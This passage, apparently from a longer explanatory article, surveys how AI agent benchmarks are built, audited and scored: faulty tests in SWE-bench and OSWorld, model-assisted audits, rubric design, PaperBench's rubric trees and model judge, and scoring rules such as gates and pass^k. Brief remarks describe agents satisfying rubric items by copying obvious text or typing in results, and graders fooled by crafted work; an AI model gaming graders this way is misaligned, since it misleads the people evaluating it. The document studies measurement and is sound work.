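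The stronger tests can be unfair. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 sets required details of the developers' own solution. They corrected these sets before calculating the figures above. Excluding those 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected fixes, or 15.2%.

Some of the other rejections are debatable too. One task asks for a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five fixes worked for any password stored as text. The new test rejects all 25 because it uses a password stored as a number, which the developers' fix converts to text. *SWE-ABS* counts these fixes as errors, but OpenAI's engineers might well have said the test imposes an unstated requirement. An estimate of 10–20% wrong passes seems reasonable, though the upper end depends on how much an agent should anticipate.

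The two kinds of error bias a score in opposite directions. If 19.8% of the passes behind the 80.9% score were wrong and the system deserved every failure, its true success rate would be about 65%. If every pass were right and all 82 flawed tasks had rejected good work, it would be about 97%. Neither extreme is likely, and the errors partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much from the score alone.

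### Repaired releases

Benchmark developers who learn of faulty tasks can remove or fix them and publish a new version. XLANG Lab did this with OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a desktop computer. According to XLANG, 15 months after the original release, about ten people spent around two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025.

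*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified had marked as failures and found that ten (17.5%) of the failures were undeserved. Two language models reviewed every recording. Two groups of people, working separately and without seeing the models' verdicts, then reviewed all the cases where the models disagreed and a sample of the others. In eight of the ten, the agent had done what the task asked, but the automatic check rejected the result. The other two involved broken tasks, such as a request for the battery level of a simulated computer that has no battery. With only 57 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. The 17.5% is a share of failed runs, so it isn't comparable with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which is a share of tasks.

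Repairing faulty tasks can change scores a good deal. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 faulty tasks in version 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points, though on the fitted trend an agent that scored 60% before the repairs would score only about 64.5% after them. More than half of the change came from five tasks whose instructions hadn't matched their tests. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%. The ranking of the agents stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean no change), and no agent moved more than three places. The two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for weak agents, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

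The rankings changed more under the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS*, where the correlation was 0.82. That comparison covers only the top 30 agents, whose original scores were close together. Repairs are most likely to change the order of closely ranked agents at the top of a leaderboard, which is the order people care about.

Some faults last for years because they look like ordinary mistakes by the agent. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists corrections to a set of office tasks first released in 2024. In 56 tasks that asked for a chart from a given date onwards, the answer key stopped at the last day with data, so agents that continued to the current day were marked wrong even though they had followed the instructions. Another task asked for the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the answer key left out everyone with no overdue tasks.

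Once a benchmark is repaired, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG tells users of the latest version to compare their results with the updated ones. Epoch AI warns that the task instructions keep changing, which makes comparisons over time uncertain. *OSWorld 2.0* deals with this by freezing the tasks, code, websites and computer images of each release under a dated label. Corrections go into a new release, and the builders advise comparing scores only within a release.

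### Should models do the auditing?

Language models are good at comparing several long files for contradictions, a part of auditing that people find tedious. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment together. For the invoice task, a model with all of these files might notice that the request sets a 2% late fee while the script calculates 1.5%.

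The 102 data-analysis tasks in ScienceAgentBench went through several rounds of review with nine subject experts. A later check still found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. One task required the agent to analyse a particular heart recording, but the reference solution used a different file. Another required drugs to be listed in chemical notation, but the grading script checked for their names.

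A second set contained 50 biology tasks, in which independent experts had already found 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The models also caught a reference solution that silently dropped two samples from the data, which the experts had missed. The whole audit cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task. It produced 383 findings that someone had to sort through, many of them duplicates or matters of taste.

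Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did the same on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their auditor reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found the pylint and sympy flaws independently of OpenAI's post. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The 25.7% therefore probably includes some false alarms, but it also leaves out any problems the auditor missed.

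Models make too many errors to remove tasks unaided. Buchanan and colleagues compared their model auditor's verdicts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the final list of repairs. Of the tasks the auditor flagged, 57.1% needed repair, and it flagged 71.4% of the tasks that did. Since 28 of the 89 tasks were faulty, these rates imply that it flagged 35 tasks, 20 of them faulty. Deleting all 35 would have removed 15 of the 61 sound tasks and left 8 faulty ones among the remaining 54, or 15%. These rates may overstate the auditor's accuracy, because its suggestions helped to produce the list of repairs.

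Deciding how to fix a task also takes human judgment. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asked agents to speed up a database query, but the test failed any solution that altered the database file, a rule the instructions didn't mention. The maintainers added the rule to the instructions instead of dropping it from the test, a choice that affects what the task measures. In their system, a model can propose a repair but can't make one without a maintainer's approval.

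Models should therefore guide human reviewers rather than replace them. They cost little enough to run on every task and can point reviewers to the exact lines that seem to conflict. Reviewers then decide whether the conflict is real and what a fair task would require. It helps if they form their own opinion before seeing the model's, as OpenAI's engineers did, because a confident explanation from a model is easy to accept.

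Reviewers should also check a random sample of the tasks that the model did not flag. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so nobody knows how many of the other 445 are broken. In a smaller trial on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, people reviewed every task. Buchanan and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 tasks their auditor flagged were defective. The auditor missed a wrong reference answer, a question with two plausible answers, and a grader that could give different verdicts on the same work.

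## How is success on a task divided into rubric items?

To write a rubric, an expert lists what a competent professional would require, then turns each requirement into an item that a grader can mark yes or no. Many faulty tasks go wrong at this step. For example, the pylint tests in SWE-bench Verified required a function name that no user had asked for.

### From a request to a list

In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary digital tasks, at least three curators write each rubric and must agree at every step. They list what the user asked for and what the user would reasonably expect, since a request rarely mentions everything that matters to the user. In the paper's example, someone who asks for help with a move from Florida to Minnesota may not mention the cold but would expect advice about it. The curators separate criteria that code can check, such as arithmetic, from those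 that need judgment, and group all the criteria by the deliverables the user requested. Finally, they try the rubric on good and bad pilot results and revise it.

Implied requirements can make a rubric unfair. The request in the invoice task says only to chase overdue invoices. Most bookkeepers would leave out a customer who is disputing the bill, so a rubric can fairly require this as long as the customer records show which accounts are in dispute. It would be unfair to require a particular greeting in the emails just because the expert who wrote the rubric prefers it.

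*MA-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on military planning, has six rules for wording an item. The invented items in the right-hand column each break one of them:

| Rule | What it requires | An invoice item that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One claim or action | "Computes late fees and logs each contact" |
| Binary | Met or not met | "Rate the emails from 1 to 10" |
| Observable | Visible in the work, not in the agent's intentions | "Understands the company's credit policy" |
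| Grounded | Backed by evidence that the item cites | "Charges a normal late fee" |
| Self-contained | Gradable without opening the source files | "Charges the fee in the terms of sale" |
| Non-duplicative | No overlap with another item | "Emails no disputed customers", next to "leaves out disputed accounts" |

Under these rules, an instruction to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" becomes two items. *MA-Bench* also bans vague tests of completeness, judgments of prose quality, and items that a model can satisfy by copying obvious text. "Mentions late fees" would therefore be a bad rubric item for an invoice task, since an agent can mention fees without calculating any. Other benchmarks are less strict about yes-or-no items. *EverydayBench*, for example, scores each deliverable 1, 3 or 5, with a written description of each level.

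A rubric can be bad even if every item in it is sound. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, defines several faults of the rubric as a whole. A rubric may leave out a requirement that the request implies, give nearly the same score to good and poor work, or let a model raise its score without making the answer more correct or useful.

### Rewriting a vague item

Suppose the builder of the invoice task had replaced the rubric's first three items, worth 6 points in total, with a single 6-point item, "handles the accounts properly". An agent finds every overdue invoice and calculates every fee correctly, but also drafts an email to a customer who disputes the bill. One grader might consider the email a small slip and award 6 points, while another might award none. Both could defend their scores, because the item doesn't define "properly" or specify where the grader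 should look.

The builder probably had three requirements in mind:

| Rewritten item | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| The list contains all 14 unpaid invoices due before June 1, and no others | The agent's list and the builder's list |
| No draft goes to Harlow or Finch, the two customers with open disputes | The drafts folder |
| Each draft asks for the unpaid balance plus a 2% late fee, such as $1,224 on a balance of $1,200 | The drafts and the builder's table of amounts |

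With 2 points per item, the same agent now gets 4 points from any careful grader, and the verdicts show what it did wrong.

These items could still be smaller. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, calls an item atomic if a response can't be both right and wrong under it. An agent that lists all 14 overdue invoices plus one that isn't due yet is both right and wrong under the first item. The builder could split that item into "lists every overdue invoice" and "lists no other invoices", which makes sense if missing an invoice matters much less to the company than wrongly demanding payment. If any error makes the list useless, an exact match is a single requirement and can stay one item.

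The wording also determines whether an agent loses points twice for one mistake. The fee item covers "each draft", so an agent that overlooks an invoice but gets the other amounts right fails only the item about the list. But an agent that writes no drafts would pass both the fee item and the dispute item, since no draft has a wrong amount or goes to the wrong customer, so the builder has to add a condition, such as a minimum number of drafts.

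### Reading a rubric against different attempts

A rubric can look complete until someone compares it with actual attempts at the task. *RubricCraft* (2026) illustrates this with an invented request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, every total is right, and no other sheet has been modified. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

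The pasted numbers get full marks under the rubric, although they will be wrong once someone edits a monthly figure. Graders might also disagree about whether restyling a header counts as modifying a sheet. Someone who read only the rubric would probably miss both problems.

Unlike planted mistakes, varied attempts can reveal differences that nobody expected, and the builder has to decide which ones matter. For instance, one attempt might fill a column of totals with formulas while another enters fixed numbers. The user never asked for formulas, but most people who want a column of totals would expect it to update. The attempts should come from several models, or the rubric may be fitted to the habits of one.

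### Four ways to classify an item

Rubric items differ in what they inspect, how a grader decides them, what role they play, and where the requirement comes from. Some items for the invoice task show the range (the payment plan is a new, optional item):

| Item | Inspects | Decided by | Role | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the overdue invoices | Result | Code | Required | The request |
| Leave out disputed accounts | Result | Code | Required | Professional practice |
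| Write suitable emails | Result | Judgment | Required | Professional practice |
| Offer a payment plan to a loyal customer | Result | Judgment | Optional | Professional practice |
| Send something without approval | Steps | Code | Pitfall | The company's safety rule |

A pitfall is something the agent should avoid, so a "yes" on a pitfall item means the agent made the mistake. *Beyond Fluency* gives such items a maximum score of zero, because the best outcome is that the error is absent. A grader can easily score these items backwards, so builders should word pitfalls as the mistake itself and label them clearly.

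*LifeSearch* records most of these properties for every item. Its experts mark each item as objective or subjective, as an explicit request or a reasonable implicit one, and as a must-have or a nice-to-have, and assign its weight separately. *MA-Bench* classifies items by origin in more detail. The answer to a Tier 1 item appears in a single document, while a Tier 2 item requires combining several facts. Tier 3 items are planning judgments that no document contains, such as whether a plan identifies the conflict between protecting civilians now and a regime-change mission still awaiting approval. That item has a yes-or-no answer, but two experienced planners could easily disagree about whether a vague sentence in the plan satisfies it.

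Labels like these show which kinds of requirements an agent misses, which a single percentage cannot show. For example, an agent that meets nearly every explicit requirement and only half of the implicit ones follows instructions well but lacks the habits of the profession.

### PaperBench

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, divides each task further than almost any other benchmark. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and asked agents to replicate the experiments from scratch. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications, but not the rubric, and it may not look at the original authors' code. It must write a program that reruns the experiments. After the agent stops, the harness runs the program on a fresh machine so that graders can tell results the program produces from numbers the agent typed in.

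Each rubric is a tree. The requirement at the top is that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. Below it are the individual contributions, then the experiments behind each one, and so on down to the "leaves", which are single pass-or-fail requirements. The builders kept splitting until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. If a requirement has children with weights $w_i$ and scores $s_i$, its own score is their weighted average:

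$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The invoice rubric would make a small tree. One branch, "work out who owes what", has a weight of 6 and contains the first three items. The other, "contact them and keep records", has a weight of 4 and contains the remaining four. An agent that meets two of the three items in the first branch and three of the four in the other scores

$$\frac{6 \times \frac{2}{3} + 4 \times \frac{3}{4}}{10} = 0.70$$

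The flat rubric gives the same score, but the tree helps when the builder wants more detail in one place. If "write suitable emails" were split into five smaller items, they would share its old weight of 1 in 10. In a flat list without weights, the emails would go from one of seven items to five of eleven.

PaperBench's leaves are of three types. Adding up the counts for the 20 papers gives these totals:

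| Type of leaf | What it checks | Leaves | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code seems to implement something correctly | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | A particular step ran | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result match | A result agrees with the paper | 566 | 7% |

Result leaves alone would be enough in principle, since replication means matching the results, but an agent that wrote nearly all of the code correctly could then score zero. With the other two types, that agent can earn partial credit. Code leaves alone wouldn't be enough, because a grader can't reliably tell whether complicated code works without running it.

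The benchmark's 8,316 leaves are unevenly distributed across papers. The largest rubric, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 are execution leaves. The smallest has 69, and the median is 192. Since every paper counts equally in the final average, a typical leaf in the smallest rubric affects the overall score about 28 times as much as one in the largest. Many leaves can also fail together, because an agent that doesn't supply the program that reruns the experiments fails every execution and result leaf.

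Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of the project. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, which then went through several rounds of internal review before the paper's author corrected it and resolved ambiguities. Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to meet. Even so, Starace and colleagues say many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

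### Testing PaperBench's judge

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a language model as its judge. For each leaf, the judge sees the paper, the requirement, nearby parts of the rubric and the most relevant files from the agent's work. To test it, the builders took partial replications of five papers, graded every leaf by hand, and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. The figures are averages over the papers:

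| Judge | Verdicts that matched the human's | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | none |
| GPT-4o | 74% | $120 |
| o3-mini | 83% | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | $830 |

They chose o3-mini as the judge because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. The judge still got about one leaf in six wrong, and they left it to others to test it against work designed to fool it.

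### Where PaperBench scores stand

In 2025, the best agent in the main test, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers.

Recent PaperBench scores differ widely between versions of the benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the full version in April 2026 for *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and their own multi-agent system scored 33.7% with the open-weight model GLM-5. On individual papers, GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.5% to 57.1%. But in August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, listed PaperBench scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5.

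Qwen used Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code leaves, without running the code. The best Code-Dev score in the 2025 paper was 43.4%, so models have become much better at writing code that looks right to a judge. But Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between Code-Dev and full scores, so 93% on Code-Dev doesn't mean that a model can replicate 93% of a paper. The judges have also changed, with Chen and colleagues using GPT-5.4, at a cost of about $832 for all 20 papers, and Qwen using Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues also gave agents 24 hours per paper, twice the limit in the 2025 tests.

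The April scores predate the strongest current models, which would probably do much better on the full benchmark. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark of 93 replication tasks across scientific disciplines, gives some idea of how much better. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but scored at least 90% on only 13 tasks. Current agents can therefore complete most of a typical replication, but seldom all of it.

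### Shorter rubrics for ordinary work

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 rubric items for each job and labelled each item by its role. Work that misses a "critical" item is unacceptable, "important" items should be met, "optional" items are welcome extras, and "pitfalls" are things to avoid, such as factual errors. Freelancers also grade the agents' work, marking each item pass or fail and adding a written comment.

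The freelancers who wrote the rubrics saw the job post and its attachments, but not the client's messages with the original worker or the work the client paid for. Their rubrics therefore record what an expert thinks the client wanted. That judgment is probably close to correct for the simple, well-defined jobs in *UpBench*. For vaguer jobs, a client may have cared about something that appears only in the messages.

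*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) grades how an agent works as well as what it produces. In one set of tasks, the agent turns design files into working web pages. Four front-end engineers wrote a guide to the right workflow and based the rubric on events that a judge can find in the record of the run. One such event is creating a file of shared colours and other styles before building the parts of the page. A judge can verify that, whereas "planned the work well" is a matter of opinion. The invoice task could have a similar item, such as "opened the dispute notes before drafting the first email".

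Gupta and Chandwani give the agent the same guide, so it is fairer to grade the order of its steps. The process score then shows whether an agent follows a good procedure when given one, but not whether it would have worked that way without the guide. The judges score each requirement from 1 to 5 instead of yes or no.

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades intermediate decisions too, but mostly ones that affect whether the answer can be trusted. Its 388 tasks use the simulated folders of five office workers, which contain 20,476 files in all. An agent might write a plausible summary from an obsolete version of a file, so the rubrics also cover whether it found the right files and versions. Domain experts wrote the tasks and reference answers by hand, and language models only helped to verify and refine the rubrics. The labelling took over 2,500 hours, or at least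 6.4 hours per task.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave models a much larger role. Its 200 long web tasks are based largely on people's real browsing histories, and GPT-5.4 wrote most of them, together with their rubrics. Each rubric item has a requirement and a note on how a grader should verify it. One of the researchers checked every item, and a model with web search compared the verification notes with the live websites.

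Some of the resulting items are rather large. One task asks for a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, and a single item requires the itinerary to include every stadium, each with an official game date and the teams playing. An agent that gets one date wrong fails that item just as surely as an agent that lists no stadiums. The average number of items per task therefore says little about how much each item demands:

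| Benchmark | Items per task | Who wrote the items |
|---|---|---|
| Odysseys | 3–12, average 6.1 | Mostly a model, with every item checked by a researcher |
| LH-Bench, web pages | 12, each scored from 1 to 5 | Front-end engineers wrote the process items |
| UpBench | 5–20 | Freelancers in the field |
| Workspace-Bench | Average 19.1 | Domain experts, with help from models |
| LifeSearch | Average 19.8 | Subject experts |
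| MA-Bench | 74–170 | Planning experts |
| PaperBench | 69–1,963, average 416 | Engineers and the papers' authors |

### Items that nobody can settle

Even experts write rubric items that no grader can decide. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test for model judges built from rubrics that people had already validated, taken from four existing benchmarks of research reports and coding. Peng and colleagues audited 300 of the items and found most were fine, but they removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or unverifiable.

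Some of the removed items called for a personal preference or combined several independent conditions. Others depended on information the grader didn't have. For example, an item may require the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source. A report that met it in March could fail in June, and two graders searching on the same day might find different figures. Specifying a source and a cut-off date would make the item gradable.

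A rate of 6% is low for a single item but matters in a long rubric. If such faults were spread at random, the chance that a rubric of 20 items contained at least one would be

$$1 - 0.94^{20} = 0.71$$

If 6% of items are faulty and the faults are independent, the seven-item invoice rubric has a 35% chance of containing at least one faulty item. Real faults probably cluster in the work of particular writers, which would leave more rubrics without any. The 6% also reflects Peng and colleagues' need for a verdict that other people could reproduce. An item that asks for an elegant design might be acceptable in a benchmark graded by experienced designers.

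Even with these items removed, two groups of people who labelled the rest independently disagreed on 9.6% of the verdicts.

### Should a model write the rubric?

The main argument for letting a model draft the items is cost. At $100 an hour, even 30 hours of expert work on a PaperBench rubric would come to $3,000, while a model can produce a draft in minutes for very little. Someone still has to check the draft. If each item takes two minutes, checking the 1,225 items in *Odysseys* would take about 41 hours, which a small team can manage. The 8,316 leaves in PaperBench would take 277 hours, and a requirement about an unfamiliar experiment would probably take longer than two minutes to check.

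Starace and colleagues tried to have models write whole PaperBench rubrics and found the results unreliable, even after a lot of work on the instructions. They also found long drafts hard to review and correct. They used models like o1, and current models are far better at reading technical papers, so this is weak evidence about what a model could draft today.

*LH-Bench* more directly compares rubrics written by a language model with the engineers' rubrics. Three model judges scored the same 92 web-page runs using each set. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.46 with the model's rubrics and 0.60 with the engineers'. This substantial improvement in agreement doesn't show that the judges were right more often. The engineers had also tied their rubrics to observable events, and a model told to do the same might have closed some of the gap.

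Coverage is harder to compare. *Rubricon* (2026) has models improve a draft rubric by adding criteria and then pruning the enlarged set. In the first round, the additions made rubrics 33–60% longer, and pruning then removed 8–20% of the enlarged set. After two rounds, the rubrics were 19–82% longer than the drafts. This suggests that a model's first draft leaves out a good deal, although some of the added criteria may be trivial or may still overlap despite the pruning.

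A model may also write a different rubric each time it is given the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) separates this problem from inconsistent judging. The judge first grades the same code several times with a fixed rubric, so any change in the score comes from the judge. A model then writes new rubrics for the same task, and any additional variation comes from the choice of items. Builders could run the same test on human experts, but they would have to pay several experts to each write a rubric for the same task.

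Consistent rubrics can still all omit the same requirement, and a repeatability test won't reveal the omission. A reviewer may also miss it, because a wrong item is easier to notice than a missing one. For most agent tasks, the expert should therefore list the requirements before looking at the model's draft. The expert can then use the draft to find gaps in the list, rejecting any suggestion that a competent professional wouldn't insist on.

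## How do item verdicts become one score?

Once a grader has decided which rubric items a run meets, a scoring rule turns the verdicts into a number. The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent does everything right on the invoice task except that it also drafts an email to a customer who disputes the bill. It fails one of the seven items, "leave out disputed accounts", which has a weight of 2 out of 10. In the formulas below, $b_i$ is 1 if the run meets item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the item's weight:

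| Rule | Formula | Score for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i$ | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| Weighted average | $\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$ | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | Pass if the weighted average is at least 0.75 | Pass |
| Penalty | (points earned − points deducted) / most points available, but never below 0 | (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 |
| Linked items | Weighted average, but a linked group earns its weight only if the run meets every item in it | 4/10 = 0.40 |
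| All-pass | $\prod_i b_i$ | 0 |
| Gate | $g \times$ weighted average | 0.80, or 0 after a breach |

The penalty row assumes that the builder deducts 2 points for including a disputed account instead of giving points for leaving them out. The row for linked items treats the first three items as one group worth 6 points, and the agent loses all 6. In the last row, $g$ is 1 if the agent followed the safety rule against sending anything without approval, and 0 otherwise. This agent only drafted its emails, so $g$ is 1 and its score stays at 0.80.

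### Averages and weights

With a plain average, splitting "write suitable emails" into five items would raise this run's score to 10/11, or 0.91, for the same work. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, avoids this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the total. Adding criteria to a category splits that share among more items. Some criteria apply only to certain tasks, but the weights of those that do apply always add up to the category's full share.

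Weights reflect a judgment about what matters, which builders can test. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests comparing the order of the weights with an expert panel's ranking of the items. It also defines "failure score retention", the share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential item and meeting all the others. If experts considered the first three invoice items essential, retention under the weighted average would be 0.80. That seems high for a run in which the agent demands money from a customer who says none is owed.

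Some evidence suggests that builders shouldn't spend too long on weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were weighted and grouped. Neither change brought consistent improvements, which suggests that the items' content matters more. The invoice run fits this, since going from a plain to a weighted average changes its score by less than 0.06. But the experiment compared ways of averaging, and the big differences in the table come from rules that aren't averages.

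### Pass marks

Many benchmarks convert the average into a pass or a fail, but they set different pass marks. The mark is 0.60 in *AgencyBench* and 0.80 in *Claw-Eval-Live*, which extends *Claw-Eval*. The invoice run passes at both marks. If the agent had also forgotten the summary sheet, it would have scored 0.70, which passes in *AgencyBench* but fails in *Claw-Eval-Live*. Pass rates from benchmarks with different marks therefore aren't comparable, even if the tasks are alike.

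A pass mark also makes small choices about weights more important. If the builder raised the weight of the dispute item from 2 to 3, the run's weighted average would fall from 0.80 to 0.73. Hardly anyone would notice that on a leaderboard of average scores, but with a pass mark of 0.75, the run would go from a pass to a fail.

### Gates

An average lets an agent make up for a serious mistake with good work elsewhere, and gates are meant to prevent this. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a task in which an agent programs a machine to cut a part. If the simulated tool collides with something or gouges the part, the score is zero, however close the shape is to the reference. A run that passes this gate earns points for accuracy, with 70% of them based on the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference and 30% on the share within 2 mm.

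*KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice problems in professional work without being told to look for them, has a gate on every task. A response that fails any mandatory item scores zero. Otherwise its score is

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{\imath}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the share of "good-to-have" items it meets and $\bar{\imath}$ is the share of "ideal" items. The reasoning is that the parts of expert work have to be right together. A financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well the agent explains it. Each mandatory item is tied to a specific failure with a real consequence, so experts can agree on the gate without agreeing on what an ideal answer looks like.

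A gate can reverse the ranking of two runs. A second run that meets the first three items and then stops without writing any emails would score 0.60 on the weighted average, below the invoice run's 0.80. If the first three items were mandatory under the *KWBench* formula, the invoice run would get 0 and the second run would get 0.40. The company couldn't use either run as it stands.

Gates can also be too harsh. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, considered a rule from another benchmark, Mind2Web 2, in which failing one critical requirement sets the whole branch of the rubric to zero. It found that this rule often gave no credit for real progress and replaced it with a softer one. In one example, an agent gets some credit for adding a missing circle to a diagram, even though it puts the circle in the wrong place and fails to update another diagram. That seems reasonable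 for measuring progress, though a user would still have to fix the slide. Gates also make grading mistakes more serious, since wrongly failing an agent on one gate sets the whole score to zero.

### Linked items and penalties

Linking is milder than a gate because a failure affects only the items tied to it. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, an item counts as failed if any of its prerequisites fails. Suppose that leaving out disputed accounts were a prerequisite for "draft one email per customer" and "log each contact". The invoice run would then meet four of seven items and score 0.57 on a plain average. The agent would lose points three times for one mistake, which benchmark builders often try to avoid, but linking makes sense when the later work has no value without the earlier step.

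*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks across 35 occupations, with 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, an average of 35.6 per task. The criteria all belong to chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and an agent earns a chain's weight only by meeting every criterion in it. In one task, a reporter needs to compare several years of water-quality records with official guidance. An agent that applied the wrong limit but still named the right high-risk community would earn nothing for a chain that covers both steps.

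The best result on the harder half of the tasks was 45.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. GPT-5.5 followed with 42.7% in OpenAI's Codex. Giving credit for each criterion separately could only have raised these scores, so they don't mean that the agents got less than half of the individual facts right. Nearly all the chains were possible to pass, since sampled runs from different agents together passed 95.4% of them at least once. However, Li and colleagues had kept only tasks where this share was above 90%.

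Penalties are useful for damage that the agent should never have caused. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a set of office tasks, first checks that the agent's file is usable. It then adds up the points for completed work, deducts points for unintended damage, and divides by the maximum an agent could earn. An idle agent therefore gets no points for avoiding damage. The score can't go below zero, so once an agent reaches zero, further damage isn't penalized.

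### Claw-Eval's formula

*Claw-Eval* combines a weighted average, a gate and a pass mark. Ye and colleagues score each run as

$$\text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness})$$

Completion is the weighted score on the task's rubric items. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors that the harness creates on purpose, such as a mail service failure. It is the share of affected tool types from which the agent later gets a successful response. The rest of the score is multiplied by the safety score, so completed work cannot make up for a violation.

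A run passes with a score of 0.75, which sounds like three quarters of the work but can mean less. If no tool has an error, robustness is set to 1. The harness created no errors in the runs behind the leaderboard, so every safe run started with 0.20 before it had done anything. The completion $c$ it needed to pass follows from the formula:

$$0.8c + 0.2 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.6875$$

The invoice run, with completion of 0.80, would score 0.84. It could also forget the summary sheet and still pass with 0.76.

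The same 0.20 raises the average scores and narrows the gaps between them. Ye and colleagues found only 27 safety violations in more than 2,000 runs by five models, so nearly all runs probably got the full bonus. If so, an average score of 80.4% means about 75.5% completion, and the weakest model's 44.4% means about 30.5%. The gap in completion would be about 45 points, compared with 36 points in the scores.

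### Scoring several runs

Builders also need a rule for combining several runs of the same task. The older of two common rules is pass@k, the share of tasks an agent passes at least once in $k$ runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit it to Kulal and colleagues (2019) in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It suits programming, where tests can identify a working attempt. In the 2021 paper, the model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

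A customer with a billing question gets only one attempt, and nobody picks out the best of a hundred. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced pass^k, the share of tasks an agent passes in all $k$ runs. If an agent has done a task $n$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

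and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The bracketed terms count ways of choosing $k$ runs. Say an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of the invoice task. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.47. Every choice of three contains at least one success, because there were only two failures, so pass@3 is 1.

On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be only 2%. The model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which the single-run average can't show.

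Pass@k means different things in different benchmarks. In *AgencyBench*, $k$ is the number of feedback rounds an agent gets on one attempt, so its pass@2 measures how well the agent uses feedback more than whether it gets lucky on a second try.

### What Claw-Eval found

Ye and colleagues tested 14 models on the 199 workflow and consultation tasks, with three runs per task. These are some of the results:

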